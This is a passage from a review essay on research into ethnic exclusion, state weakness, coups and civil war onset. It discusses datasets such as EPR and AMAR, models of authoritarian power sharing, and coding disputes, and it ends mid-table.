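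Some of their best evidence concerns foreign protection. Before 1990, France was ready to send troops to defend friendly governments in its former African colonies. In that period, three civil wars began in the 16 former French colonies south of the Sahara, or 0.65 per 100 country-years, compared with 17 in the region's other 25 states, or 2.4 per 100. Differences in grievances seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the two groups of countries differ in many other ways, and the gap was no longer statistically significant once the model controlled for other factors.

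### What low income measures

Fearon and Laitin read low income mainly as a sign of a weak state, with poorly paid police, few roads and an army that loots because it is underpaid. They acknowledge that poverty may also make rebels easier to recruit, and say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

Economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler put more weight on recruitment. *Greed and grievance in civil war* (2004), their study of the years 1960 to 1999, treats a rebellion much like an organisation that has to cover its costs. It needs money, recruits and somewhere safe from the army. As evidence that recruits respond to what they give up by joining, they cite the Russian civil war. Soldiers on both sides, most of them peasants, deserted ten times as often in summer, when the harvest was due, as in winter.

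Collier and Hoeffler divided each country's history into five-year periods and estimated the chance that a war began in each one. They counted only wars with at least 1,000 combat deaths a year, a higher threshold than Fearon and Laitin's, and found 79. Because of missing data, their main model covered 688 periods and 46 wars. An average country had an estimated 11.5 per cent chance of war in five years. The chance was 8.6 per cent if ten percentage points more of its boys were in secondary school, and about 10 per cent if its economy had grown one percentage point faster each year. A country that had just ended a civil war had a 32 per cent chance of another.

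Collier and Hoeffler cannot observe rebels' motives, so they do not claim to have shown that rebels are greedy, although their title suggests it. They say that their results fit bandits and sincere rebels equally well, provided that sincere grievances are common everywhere. Poverty could also lead to war as a grievance in itself, but they doubt this because inequality should then predict war too, and it did not.

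One grievance measure remained in their main model. They reasoned that a minority may fear permanent exclusion, even in a democracy, if people vote along ethnic lines and one group has a majority. They therefore marked countries whose largest group makes up 45 to 90 per cent of the population, and found that such "ethnic dominance" nearly doubled the risk of war. The result is suggestive but fragile, since it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, weakened when they changed the range, and lost significance when they used income in place of schooling. Fearon and Laitin tested a similar idea, a majority facing a sizeable minority, and found no evidence for it.

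In *Do Men Rebel because the State Is Weak?*, Kubo reanalysed Fearon and Laitin's data and questioned whether all civil wars have the same causes. He separated wars of secession from wars for control of the central government. Income, the newness of the state and instability predicted both, but population predicted only secession. This fits poorly with Fearon and Laitin's explanation that a large population makes a country harder to police, since that should help every kind of rebel. Kubo suggests instead that large countries have regions big enough to be viable states.

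Income inequality had some effect on wars for control of the government, but not in every version of the model. Kubo also found that countries recognising regional languages had more ethnic and secessionist wars, the reverse of what a simple theory of grievance predicts.

### Diversity is not exclusion

None of these tests measured who held office. In Burundi, a Tutsi minority ruled for decades over a Hutu majority who spoke the same language and largely shared the same religion. A researcher who looked only at language and religious policy would have found little discrimination there, although the state was among the most ethnically exclusive in Africa.

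The null result for discrimination is therefore only weak evidence against the view that exclusion causes war. Fearon and Laitin had good grounds for rejecting the claim, common among journalists and politicians, that ethnic diversity leads to violence. But they went beyond their evidence when they wrote that broad ethnic and political grievances do not help predict where wars start. They had tested only some grievances and had left out political exclusion, which later proved the most important in the EPR studies.

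### The 2007 exchange over minority rule

Lars-Erik Cederman and Luc Girardin tried to supply the missing measure in a 2007 article, "Beyond Fractionalization". They identified the ethnic group or coalition in power in each of 89 countries in Eurasia and North Africa. They then built an index, N*, based on a model of politics as a contest between those in power and each excluded group. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is highest where a small group rules over larger ones. It predicted civil war, while fractionalisation did not.

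*Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset* (Fearon, Kasara and Laitin 2007), published in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, showed that the result depended on very few countries. Cederman and Girardin had coded only Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates as ruled by a minority, and all but the Emirates had civil wars. Without these four countries, the estimate for N* was too imprecise to support any conclusion.

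Fearon and colleagues then recoded individual countries. Cederman and Girardin had treated Syria as ruled by a coalition of Sunnis and Alawites, but Fearon and colleagues thought the Alawites, a minority of the population, dominated it. In the original analysis, a country at the top of the N* index had nearly six times the odds of war of one at the bottom. Recoding Syria cut that to less than twice the odds, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Also counting Lebanon as a case of power sharing, because a 1943 pact divided its top offices among the main groups, left almost no effect.

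Fearon and colleagues also suspected that hindsight had affected the codes. Lebanon might have counted as a success for power sharing if it had stayed at peace, and Syria might have looked more like minority rule if it had gone to war. Syria did go to war after an uprising began against its Alawite president in 2011, but both data sets end before then. One later case is not enough to support an index that rested on four countries, but it shows how much the 2007 result depended on when the data ended.

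Fearon and colleagues recorded the ethnicity of the head of state or government in 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. Civil wars began in 2.05 per cent of years under leaders from outside the largest ethnic group, and in 1.53 per cent of years under leaders from that group. With other factors held constant, the odds of war were about a third higher under minority leaders, but the difference was not statistically significant. The coding most favourable to the hypothesis that minority rule makes war more likely no longer counted leaders such as Canada's Québécois prime ministers as minority rulers. It raised the difference to 44 per cent, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Comparing each country with itself over time gave a much larger but very uncertain estimate of about 2.75 times the odds. The association between minority leaders and war was strongest in Eurasia and North Africa and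 absent from sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America.

Fearon and colleagues refuted the claim that N* was a robust predictor, but a leader's ethnicity is also a poor measure of exclusion. In sub-Saharan Africa, leaders came from outside the largest ethnic group in almost 60 per cent of years. Many countries there have no ethnic majority, and a president from a small group may govern with ministers from several others. Majorities can also exclude minorities. Fearon and colleagues cite the Kurds, who rebelled in Turkey and Iran, where the largest group governed, as well as in Iraq, where a minority did. This weakens the case that minority rule causes war, but it is what one would expect if exclusion causes it.

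They had considered coding the ethnic make-up of cabinets but thought it would be difficult, especially in Africa, because the power of the same ministry varies so much between countries. Cederman, Wimmer and Min took up that task in the EPR data. The data covered the whole world, which met the objection that everything depended on four countries. The worry about hindsight remained, because experts still judged past power knowing which groups had later rebelled.

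### Exclusion in rich and poor countries

Cederman, Wimmer and Min used the new data to answer the argument that grievances are too common to explain where rebellions start. In a passage quoted by the politics site Good Authority, they accept that feasibility matters but argue that competition for control of the state leads excluded groups into war. They link about half of the conflicts since the Second World War to this competition.

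The estimate that excluded groups run about three times the risk at every level of income is partly a product of the study's equation, which adds income and exclusion as separate terms and so makes the odds ratio for exclusion the same everywhere. The result shows that poverty does not account for the effect of exclusion, but the size of that effect could still differ between countries such as Norway and Chad.

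Even if exclusion multiplies the odds of rebellion by the same factor everywhere, it adds much more risk in poor countries. For example, a group with a share of power might have a 0.5 per cent chance of rebelling each year in a poor country and a 0.05 per cent chance in a rich one. If exclusion multiplies the odds by 3.4, it adds about 1.2 percentage points in the poor country and only 0.12 in the rich one. Fearon and Laitin's finding that the richest fifth of countries are almost immune to civil war is therefore compatible with an effect of exclusion. Rich states can exclude groups with little risk of war, so the absence of war there does not show that the groups accept their position.

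### Strong groups with little power

If anger supplies a motive and opportunity supplies the means, the groups most likely to rebel should be those that have both. Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, tested a version of this idea. They start from a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the share of a country's wealth and offices that a group gets in peacetime, $m$ its probability of winning a war against the government, $S$ the total value at stake and $c$ the cost of fighting. The group gains by rebelling if

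$$c < (m-p)\,S.$$

A group that gets 10 per cent in peacetime but has a 40 per cent chance of winning should fight if its losses from war would be less than 30 per cent of what is at stake. A group that gets nothing in peacetime but has only a 2 per cent chance of winning will almost never find war worthwhile. The equation leaves out emotional grievance but includes the effect of exclusion, which lowers the group's peacetime share, $p$.

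$m$ is hard to estimate for groups that have never fought. Morelli and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm on 657 observations of conflicts in Africa and Asia, and treated the side that lost fewer people relative to its population as the winner. This rule matched the recorded victor in 77 per cent of the wars they could check. The algorithm then used 198 characteristics, including a group's location, population, foreign support and history of war, to predict how any group would fare against its government.

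Its predictions were right about 70 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. That baseline is hard to reconcile with the reported government victory rate of about 80 per cent in the training cases, since always predicting a government victory should then have beaten the algorithm. The measure improves on simple headcounts but is still rough.

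They measured political power with the EPR scale and, in 14 African countries, with each group's cabinet seats relative to those of the ruling group. They called a group mismatched if it was in the top quarter for military strength but the bottom half for political power, or in the bottom quarter for strength but the top half for power. They compared groups within the same country and year, across 44 countries in Africa and the Middle East from 1992 to 2012. Because the groups compared all face the same state, state weakness cannot explain the results.

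Groups whose political power did not match their strength were about five percentage points more likely to be fighting the government in a given year, against an average of 11 per cent. The gap was 4.4 points when the researchers also compared each group with itself over time. In that comparison, only groups with less power than their strength warranted had a higher risk. As the theory predicts, small mismatches made no difference, but large ones mattered a great deal. Mismatch seemed to matter more in poorer countries, but the difference was within the margin of error.

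The most telling evidence about weak groups comes from 30 cases in which a group lost political power. Conflict followed within five years in only ten of them. The groups that fought had lost as much power as those that did not, typically falling from junior partner to powerless, but their median estimated chance of winning was 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the others. If this holds more widely, the large effect of losing power in the 2010 study comes mainly from groups strong enough to contest the loss, and weak groups can be excluded without much risk of war.

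Thirty cases is a small number. The study measures whether a group is fighting in a given year, so it mixes the start of wars with their continuation. A group's history of war helps to predict its strength, so strength may partly reflect an existing habit of fighting. The regressions also do not include exclusion as a separate variable, so some of the effect attributed to mismatch may be due to exclusion. Morelli and colleagues call their findings mainly descriptive and say they cannot rule out that conflict builds a group's military strength.

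### Distance from the capital

Geography is central to the opportunity argument because rebels far from the capital are harder to police. In *Politically Relevant Ethnic Groups across Space and Time*, Wucherpfennig, Weidmann and colleagues (2011) mapped the settlement areas of EPR's groups and reran the 2010 study with each group's distances from the capital and the border included. Groups far from the capital and close to a border were more likely to be involved in wars over territory. Neither distance had any effect on wars over control of the government.

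If remoteness mattered mainly because it helps rebels hide, it should help those who want to take the capital as well as those who want to secede. It may help both, but rebels who aim at the government also need to be near it, which could cancel out the advantage. A simpler explanation is that remoteness shapes what a group wants. A group on the border can imagine a state of its own or union with kin next door, while a group scattered around the capital has little territory to secede with. If so, a variable that researchers usually treat as a measure of opportunity also partly measures motive.

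Morelli and colleagues found the reverse pattern for military strength. Being stronger than its political position warranted made a group more likely to fight, but mainly in wars over the central government. No single set of conditions seems to favour both kinds of war.

### What would separate the two views

As Good Authority noted when the 2010 study appeared, the priority is to rebuild states and their economies if wars come from weak states, and to press governments to include more groups if wars come from exclusion.

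A sharper test would put a group's exclusion, its military strength and the combination of the two into one model, and compare groups within the same country and year. If opportunity alone decides, strong groups should rebel more often, and exclusion should make no difference among equally strong groups. If grievance alone decides, excluded groups should rebel more at every level of strength. If war needs both, exclusion should greatly raise the risk of rebellion among strong groups and barely raise it among weak ones. The 30 losses of power suggest that war needs both, but a model built on the difference between strength and power assumes much of what this test would have to show.

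Better measures would help too. Kubo proposes replacing income with army size as a measure of state strength and unemployment as a measure of how easily rebels can recruit. Researchers would also need to ask people about injustice before fighting starts, because civil war itself produces intense grievances, as Fearon and Laitin note.

Sudden changes in opportunity offer another way to test this view. France began to loosen its support for African rulers in the late 1980s, which made it easier to rebel against them. If opportunity alone decides where rebellions start, wars should then have become more common across France's former colonies, whoever held power. If exclusion also matters, the increase should have been concentrated where rulers shut out large groups. This test would be imperfect, because France was also pressing these rulers to hold elections, which changed who held office at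 the same time.

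## The view that rulers exclude the groups they fear

Scholars who study grievance or opportunity mostly take the distribution of offices as given and ask which groups fight. Cederman and colleagues list this among the limits of their 2010 study. But presidents decide who sits in the cabinet and who commands the capital's garrison. If excluding a group makes rebellion about three times as likely, it is strange that so many presidents do it.

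Rulers may exclude an ethnic group, even at the risk of civil war, because they fear a coup more. A coup is a sudden seizure of power by soldiers or officials who already serve the state, and a group's leaders can use a share of the government to carry one out. On this view, rulers choose between risking a coup by including a rival group and risking a rebellion by excluding it, and many prefer to risk rebellion.

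### Why rulers turn on their allies

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, developed the argument for sub-Saharan Africa. He starts from personalist regimes, where a leader and his associates hold power and institutions matter little. Such a leader has often taken power with the help of allies from other ethnic groups, and they then share control of the army and the police. They could all benefit from dividing the offices and the money, but no court or parliament can enforce the division, and each faction still has soldiers it could use to take everything.

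Game theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit everyone fails because nobody can trust the others to keep it. An ally who doesn't want to rule alone may still worry that the ruler will move against him, so he puts loyal officers in useful posts. This looks to the ruler like preparation for a coup. Each side then has a reason to strike first.

A ruler who purges a minister usually removes others too, because the minister's threat comes from the officers who would follow him. Where officers recruit among their own kin and neighbours, those followers mostly share the minister's ethnicity, so removing one rival can lead to the exclusion of a whole group.

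The expelled leaders may rebel, but they have to build an army, while coup plotters can use the state's own troops and weapons. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of research on dictatorships, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) cite Roessler's judgement that coups are much more likely than rebellions to remove a ruler. A ruler who wants to stay in office may therefore knowingly accept a higher risk of civil war. In *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, Roessler (2016) calls this the coup–civil war trap. Laitin, who with Fearon had argued that weak states explain civil war better than grievances do, described the book as the first convincing explanation of why leaders of fragile states exclude groups that could rebel.

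A ruler who brings more groups into government also risks a coup by his existing partners. In a short review of the book, Hendrix stresses that these partners are left with less and may then plot against him. Exclusion keeps them content as well as keeping rivals away from the army.

Guarding against coups also makes rebellion easier. In *Trading coups for civil war*, the political scientist Jonathan Powell (2014) argues that leaders build up the forces that protect them from their own officers and neglect the regular army, which has to fight insurgents. Purges give the opposition people who know how to organise a fighting force. If he is right, exclusion is associated with war partly because rulers who fear coups weaken their own armies.

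### What purged allies did next

To test the argument, Roessler combined the EPR data with his own records of the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions in Africa. He found that excluding a group replaced the risk of a coup with the risk of a civil war. Rulers were also significantly more likely to exclude the groups of co-conspirators who had helped them take power than other groups in government. In the first three years after a purge, these former allies and their ethnic groups were 16 times as likely to rebel as when they had been at the top of the regime.

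That figure is close to the 17-fold increase that the worldwide model of 2010 implies for a partner newly expelled from government. The agreement adds only a little confidence, because both studies rely on EPR's codes for who held power. If these allies had started from the worldwide rate for partners in government, about a third of 1 per cent a year, their risk after the purge would be about 5 per cent a year, or 15 per cent over three years. Most purges would then lead to no rebellion within three years, which makes it easier to understand why a ruler would take the risk.

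The comparison follows the same groups before and after they lost power, so lasting differences between groups cannot explain the result. But rulers purge allies when relations have already broken down, and some of the allies they expel may have been preparing to fight. The 16-fold increase therefore combines the effect of the purge with the effect of whatever provoked it. Insiders also have little reason to start a rebellion while they can attempt a coup, so some of the increase reflects a change of method by people who were already willing to use force.

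The main cases in the book are Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Roessler studied through years of fieldwork. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir took power in 1989 with backing from Hassan al-Turabi's Islamist movement. The two fell out a decade later, and Bashir pushed Turabi from power. Some of Turabi's followers from Darfur, in the west, later led one of the two main rebel movements in the war that began there in 2003. The other movement had no such background in Bashir's government and drew on local anger over land and attacks by militias, so Darfur also provides evidence for the grievance view.

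In Congo, Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko in 1997 with the help of Rwanda's army and Congolese Tutsi fighters. In the summer of 1998 he ordered the Rwandan officers to leave, and within days his former allies revolted. This sequence fits Roessler's theory very well, but it also depended on Rwanda's readiness to send troops, and most purged allies have no neighbouring state ready to do that.

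### When sharing power pays

Many rulers do share power with rivals, so fear of a coup cannot by itself explain why groups are excluded. Jack Paine, a political scientist who uses game theory, has tried to work out when rulers share power. The central idea of Paine (2024), *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, which models the problem over many periods, is that a share of power strengthens the rival who receives it.

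Suppose control of the state is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, whether in a war or a coup. A rival group has a 30 per cent chance of winning from outside the government, so it expects 20 from a rebellion (30 − 10). The ruler could in principle keep the peace by paying the group a little more than 20. But the group has no reason to believe the payments will continue once its fighters have gone home.

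To make the promise believable, the ruler can give the group a means of defending its share, such as the defence ministry. Suppose this raises the group's chance of winning to 70 per cent. It now expects 60 from a coup and will not settle for less, which leaves the ruler 40. If the ruler shuts the group out and fights, he expects 60 (70 − 10), so he chooses war. Both sides would do better than in war if the group got 30 and the ruler 70, but the group cannot credibly promise to ask for so little once it controls the troops.

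In general, let $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ be the group's chances of winning from inside and outside the government, $S$ the value of the state and $c$ each side's cost of fighting. If the group would rebel when excluded, the ruler shares power only if

$$(q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}})\,S < 2c.$$

The left side is the value of the extra strength that office gives the group, and the right side is the total cost of a fight. The table applies the rule to four groups, with $S = 100$ and $c = 10$.

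| Chance of winning from outside | Chance of winning from inside | Ruler's payoff from excluding | Ruler's payoff from sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 100 | 65 | Exclusion without war |
| 30% | 45% | 60 | 65 | Power sharing |
| 30% | 70% | 60 | 40 | Exclusion and war |
| 60% | 70% | 30 | 40 | Power sharing |

A group with a 5 per cent chance of success would lose more than it gained by rebelling, so the ruler can ignore it. A group with a 60 per cent chance is too dangerous to exclude. The ruler excludes groups in between, and so risks war, if holding office would make them much stronger.

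Meng and colleagues describe three reasons for exclusion, using labels from another of Paine's articles. Exclusion is "opportunistic" when the group is too weak to punish the ruler, like the group in the top row. It is "greedy" when sharing would keep the peace but require the ruler to give up too much, as in the third row. It is "strategic" when the group would attack even after receiving a share. In the example, this would happen if the ruler could reliably deliver offices worth only 50 to a group that expected 60 from a coup. Only strategic exclusion fits the simple picture of a ruler who keeps out a group because it would overthrow him, because an opportunistic ruler faces a group too weak to punish him and a greedy ruler could have kept the peace by sharing.

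Paine's earlier article, *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020), adds conditions that affect a group's opportunity or desire to challenge the ruler, and illustrates them with historical cases. Sharing power is especially dangerous for rulers with few protections against coups. Paine argues that this is why the faction that took over Angola at independence fought its rivals for decades rather than share power with them. In newly independent Nigeria, members of an ethnic minority already dominated the officer corps. The government tolerated them because excluding them would probably have provoked a coup or a rebellion.

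A threat from the wider population can also unite elites. In Malaysia, business elites feared communist rule, and in South Africa under apartheid, whites feared rule by the African majority. Neither group had much reason to weaken the government with a coup, so rulers could safely include them. A stronger threat from the excluded population can therefore make a dictatorship more secure, although that population remains excluded.

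In *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, Roessler and Ohls (2018) expect rulers to share power with a rival ethnic group only when the ruling group and the rival can both mobilise strongly, which depends largely on their size and distance from the capital. Rulers have reason to include a strong rival because it could rebel if excluded. The rival is less tempted to stage a coup when the ruling group is also strong, because it would soon face a rebellion by the group it ousted.

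### Countries that contained a precolonial state

In a 2019 article, Paine used the same trade-off to explain why some African countries had much more ethnic violence than others. He compared countries where at least one ethnic group had formed a state before colonial rule, as the Ganda had in what is now Uganda, with countries where none had. As Meng and colleagues summarise the argument, the precolonial states had often fought and enslaved their neighbours. Colonial governments then ruled through these states, and rival parties competed for power at independence. Leaders from different groups therefore had little reason to trust one another's promises.

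The violence followed the pattern the trade-off predicts. In countries with a precolonial state, the favoured group took part in more coups and other groups fought more civil wars. Of the 32 major civil wars that began in the name of an African ethnic group up to 1989, 30 were in these countries. In countries without a precolonial state, sharing out cabinet posts usually worked.

Thirty of the 32 wars took place in these countries, but how striking that is depends on the share of all groups that lived there. If two-thirds did, chance alone would put about 21 of the wars there. Thirty is far more than that, though the wars were not independent events, since one war in a country can lead to another.

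The design has an important advantage over comparisons of included and excluded groups because a president's fears cannot have created precolonial states, which existed long before any modern president. But those states may have affected war in several ways. A group with a tradition of statehood may be better organised, which would give it more opportunity to rebel, and neighbours it once raided may hold a grievance against it. The 30 wars show that history mattered. They fit the coup trade-off, but they also fit these other explanations.

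### Rebellions and coups by groups in government

Groups in government do sometimes use force, as we would expect if holding office makes a group dangerous. Of the 27 onsets that the 2010 study links to partners in government, ten were secessionist and are weak evidence about coups. They typically involved splinter organisations that rejected a deal their group's leaders had accepted, such as the Albanian rebels in Macedonia. The other 17 were fights over the central government, about one for every 485 group-years.

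This count misses most of what a ruler fears. An onset requires 25 battle deaths, and a coup that succeeds in a night may kill nobody. Included groups look peaceful in these data partly because they usually use coups, which the data leave out. A ruler comparing dangers would want to know how often each kind of group removes a government. Paine reports that in Africa, members of groups with posts in the central government attempt coups more often than members of excluded groups, and succeed more often.

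Cederman and colleagues warn that results for the 27 onsets are likely to be sensitive to how they coded a handful of events, and the estimates are indeed imprecise. Even if the 17 non-secessionist onsets were independent, their true rate could plausibly lie between 0.12 and 0.33 per 100 group-years. When Cederman and colleagues analysed partners in government separately, a recent loss of status multiplied the odds of conflict by about 5.8, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.1 to 30.

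That estimate depends on two events, the coups in Togo in 1991 and Cameroon in 1984. If the coders had judged either case differently, the estimate would rest on a single coup. The two cases also do not closely match the danger Roessler describes, in which a partner uses a share of power to take the rest. In both coups, an old ruling circle was defending or trying to recover its position.

In the same analysis, there was more conflict when a junior partner represented a larger group than a senior partner did. Three events could support this finding, but Cederman and colleagues attribute one, the Sara rebellion in Chad, to an older loss of power. The other two are Burundi in 1991, where rebels claiming to represent the Hutu majority attacked a government dominated by Tutsi, and Lebanon in 1975, where Shiite leaders resented the Maronite Christians' hold on the presidency. In both cases the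 junior partners thought their share of power was too small, which is closer to grievance than to a calculated seizure of the state.

Chad is the best example of the danger that Roessler and Paine describe. A 1979 agreement gave the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry to the three main warring parties and promised to merge their armies. Before the armies merged, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and by 1982 he had won.

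### The reply from the grievance side

Those who think exclusion drives rebellion can accept much of Roessler's theory. He agrees with Cederman and colleagues that exclusion makes civil war more likely, and his explanation of why rulers exclude groups depends on this, since otherwise rulers would face no trade-off. They disagree about what would have happened if the ruler had kept the group in government. On Roessler's account there might well have been a coup, while on the grievance account there would probably have been peace.

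The fear of coups explains well why rulers exclude allies who helped them win power and still have soldiers. It explains poorly the exclusion of groups that have been outside government for generations and have few officers who could attempt a coup. Many of the groups that EPR codes as discriminated fit this description, and discriminated groups have the highest rate of rebellion apart from groups with separatist autonomy. Meng and colleagues also discuss rulers and officials who believe that their own group has a right to rule, and who may accept a destructive civil war to keep it dominant. Prejudice can therefore lead rulers to exclude a group even when they have no realistic reason to fear it.

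Anne Meng argues that sharing power is less dangerous than Roessler suggests, because some concessions stop a ruler from concentrating power. This protects other leaders' future share and removes their reason to overthrow him. She expects weak new rulers to share power because they have to, and cites Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, who took office without broad support. Strong rulers, such as Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Côte d'Ivoire, could govern without constraints. Meng and Roessler agree that a post in government makes a coup easier, but they disagree about whether a ruler's promises can be believed. The answer probably varies from country to country.

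*Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, by Julian Wucherpfennig, addresses reverse causation directly. He notes that earlier research suggests governments may respond to a threatening group in opposite ways, either bringing it in to secure peace or keeping it out to avoid a coup. Which response they choose determines whether estimates of exclusion's effect are too high or too low. If rulers excluded groups that were already twice as likely to fight, the odds ratio of 3.4 from the 2010 study would leave only about 1.7 for exclusion itself. If they instead brought such groups in, the true effect would be about 6.8. Rulers' fear of dangerous groups therefore does not by itself show that the published estimates are too high.

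### If rulers are right about whom to fear

A ruler may correctly see a group as dangerous but misunderstand why. If the group's leaders are arming because they expect a purge, the ruler's suspicion helped create the threat. Nigeria's first government had good reason to worry about its officers. In January 1966, junior officers, most of them Igbo, killed the prime minister and brought the government down. Northern officers staged a second coup in revenge that July, massacres of Igbo followed, and the Igbo-dominated east tried to secede the next year. By then each side had good reason to fear the other, and acting on those fears had increased the danger.

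If rulers generally judge the danger correctly, forcing them to admit a feared group would lower the risk of civil war by less than the 2010 estimates imply, and would raise the risk of a coup. The population could still benefit, because most coups kill far fewer people than most civil wars. But a coup is much more likely than a civil war to remove the ruler from office and perhaps kill him. Foreign governments that press for inclusion are therefore asking him to accept a personal risk for a public benefit, which gives him a strong reason to offer the group posts without power.

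This kind of pressure should work better if it comes with some protection against coups, such as foreign guarantees or a gradual merging of armed forces. In the example, these measures reduce the strength a group gains by entering government. But a group that is less able to threaten the ruler is also less able to make him keep the bargain.

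## Whether exclusion causes war or war causes exclusion

The odds ratio of 3.4 in the 2010 study compares groups that rulers excluded from government with groups they included. Rulers may exclude the groups they expect to rebel. Experts compiled the list of groups after most of the wars had begun, and they may be more likely to list a group if it once rebelled. Either problem could create a link between exclusion and rebellion, or distort a real one.

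The simplest form of reverse causation, in which a group rebels and the government then expels its leaders, is the easiest to handle. EPR's coders use the group's status from before the fighting for the year in which a war breaks out, and the 2010 model controls for the number of earlier conflicts. Neither precaution helps if the group was added to EPR's list because of its war, or if the ruler excluded the group because he expected a war.

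### Whether past wars decide which groups get counted

In a 2019 critique of the EPR data, Fearon found that 27 per cent of the 892 groups on EPR's list had experienced a conflict, compared with 14 per cent of the groups on his own list. If experts think of a group as politically relevant partly because it once rebelled, their list will contain too many groups that rebelled and too few that did not.

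A list that starts counting an ethnic group only when a struggle for power makes it important leaves out the decades in which the group was excluded and at peace. In Liberia, the groups listed in the Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) dataset change after the coup of 1980. Samuel Doe, a soldier from the Krahn people, overthrew the Americo-Liberian elite, descendants of settlers from the United States who had run the country since the nineteenth century. Doe favoured the Krahn, and when civil war came in 1989 the rebels recruited heavily among the Gio and the Mano, whom his soldiers had attacked. The ethnic divisions that mattered after 1980 were therefore partly a product of the struggle for power.

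In the 2010 data, leaving aside separatist autonomy, excluded groups rebelled about 1.75 times as often as partners in government. The two rates would be equal if the data were missing about 13,100 peaceful group-years of exclusion, or about 290 groups observed for 45 years each. That many groups could plausibly be missing, since the AMAR list has 1,202 groups, about 310 more than EPR's. But this is a worst case, because it assumes that every missing group was excluded and that none ever rebelled. The missing groups would probably also be small, and the regression already controls for group size.

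It is hard to say whether a group is excluded if nobody claims to speak for it in national politics and the state does not discriminate against it, because a ruler then has no leaders to admit or shut out. This is the case for EPR's rule of leaving such groups out, since counting them as excluded and peaceful would add groups that were never competing for power. The rule also doesn't require violence, and by Fearon's own count nearly three-quarters of the groups on EPR's list had no conflict.

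Missing groups also cannot easily explain the whole gap between 27 and 14 per cent. If both lists contained the same 240 or so groups with a conflict, Fearon's list would need about 1,700 groups to bring the share down to 14 per cent, far more than even AMAR has. The two lists probably also differ in how they draw the boundaries between groups or match wars to groups.

Birnir, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2015) point out in *Socially relevant ethnic groups, ethnic structure, and AMAR* that leaving out politically inactive groups can even hide an effect of discrimination. Suppose 100 groups face discrimination, all of them become politically active and 20 rebel. Another 100 groups face none, so only 25 become active, and 5 of those rebel. Discrimination has quadrupled the risk of rebellion, from 5 to 20 per cent. But a list of only the active groups would include 100 that face discrimination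 and 25 that don't, and 20 per cent of each would have rebelled, so discrimination would appear to have no effect.

EPR is open to this error because it lists every group that faces political discrimination but leaves out politically inactive groups that face none. It therefore overstates the effect of exclusion if most of the unlisted groups had no access to office, and understates it if most had members in government but took no part in ethnic politics.

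Fearon, Laitin, Gurr and others, who compiled AMAR, tried to avoid the problem by asking whether an identity matters in everyday life. They list a group if membership depends mainly on descent, members or outsiders regard membership as important, and members share distinguishing cultural features that many of them practise or that respected members preserve. The group must also have at least 100,000 members or make up at least 1 per cent of the country's population.

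That rule still leaves a good deal to judgement. For India, Birnir and colleagues list 18 groups, one of which, the "forward classes", contains 576 named subgroups. They divide India by religion, caste and tribe and leave out Bengalis and Marathis, while for Nigeria they use tribe and leave out religion. Splitting a large group into fifty parts, of which one rebels, lowers the share of groups that fight even though the amount of fighting is the same. Birnir and colleagues publish the subgroups so that other researchers can regroup them. But the list does not record who held power each year, so researchers would have to code several hundred more groups before using it to rerun the 2010 study.

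### Whether the results survive another list of wars

Researchers can replace the list of wars more easily than the list of groups. In *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019) define civil war as a violent challenge to a government's position as the final authority in its country. They therefore count fighting by several rebel organisations with a common political aim as one war. In Myanmar, where more than thirty armed groups have fought the state, they count one long communist insurgency and two rounds of ethnic rebellion. They also count a new war when rebels take the capital and the losers fight on, so they list four wars in Afghanistan since 1978, where many lists have one.

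They used their list to rerun the analysis in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, the country-level study of inequality between ethnic groups. The table gives coefficients on the logarithmic scale. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Characteristic of the country | UCDP/PRIO wars | Fearon and Laitin's wars | Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's wars |
|---|---|---|---|
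| Size of the largest group facing discrimination | 1.29* | 1.50* | 2.10* |
| Poverty of the poorest group relative to the country | 0.32* | 0.53* | 0.51* |
| A group has recently lost power | 0.86* | 0.33 | 1.13* |
| Groups share executive power | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.50* |

The finding on discrimination holds on all three lists of wars and is weakest on the list that the original study used. The finding on loss of power holds on two. On the third, Fearon and Laitin's, the odds ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.4, but the estimate is imprecise and could be as high as 3.4. The 2010 study found a strong effect of lost status even for wars with 1,000 deaths or more, so the weaker result may be noise.

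In the last row, which uses Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's list, countries whose groups share power have about 1.6 times the odds of a new war, contrary to the expectation that inclusion brings peace. Those wars could come from partners in government or from groups still left out, and country-level figures cannot distinguish the two.

A second rerun tested Koubi and Böhmelt's 2014 finding that exclusion raises the risk of war more in richer countries. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl substituted their own list of civil wars, the coefficient on the interaction between exclusion and income in the fullest model fell from 0.028 to 0.020 and was no longer significant. Without the interaction, the share of excluded groups had no reliable effect with either list. The evidence that discrimination and lost power are associated with war is therefore fairly robust to the choice of list, but the evidence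 that a country's total amount of exclusion predicts war, or that its effect grows with income, is not robust.

### How a ruler's choices distort the comparison

The second doubt is that rulers choose whom to exclude, and no list of groups or wars can remove it. Suppose 100 dangerous groups each have a 10 per cent chance of rebelling if excluded and a 5 per cent chance if included, while 100 docile groups have chances of 2 and 1 per cent. Exclusion doubles the risk for every group, but the difference a researcher observes between excluded and included groups depends on which 100 groups rulers exclude.

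| How rulers choose | Rebellion among excluded groups | Rebellion among included groups | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
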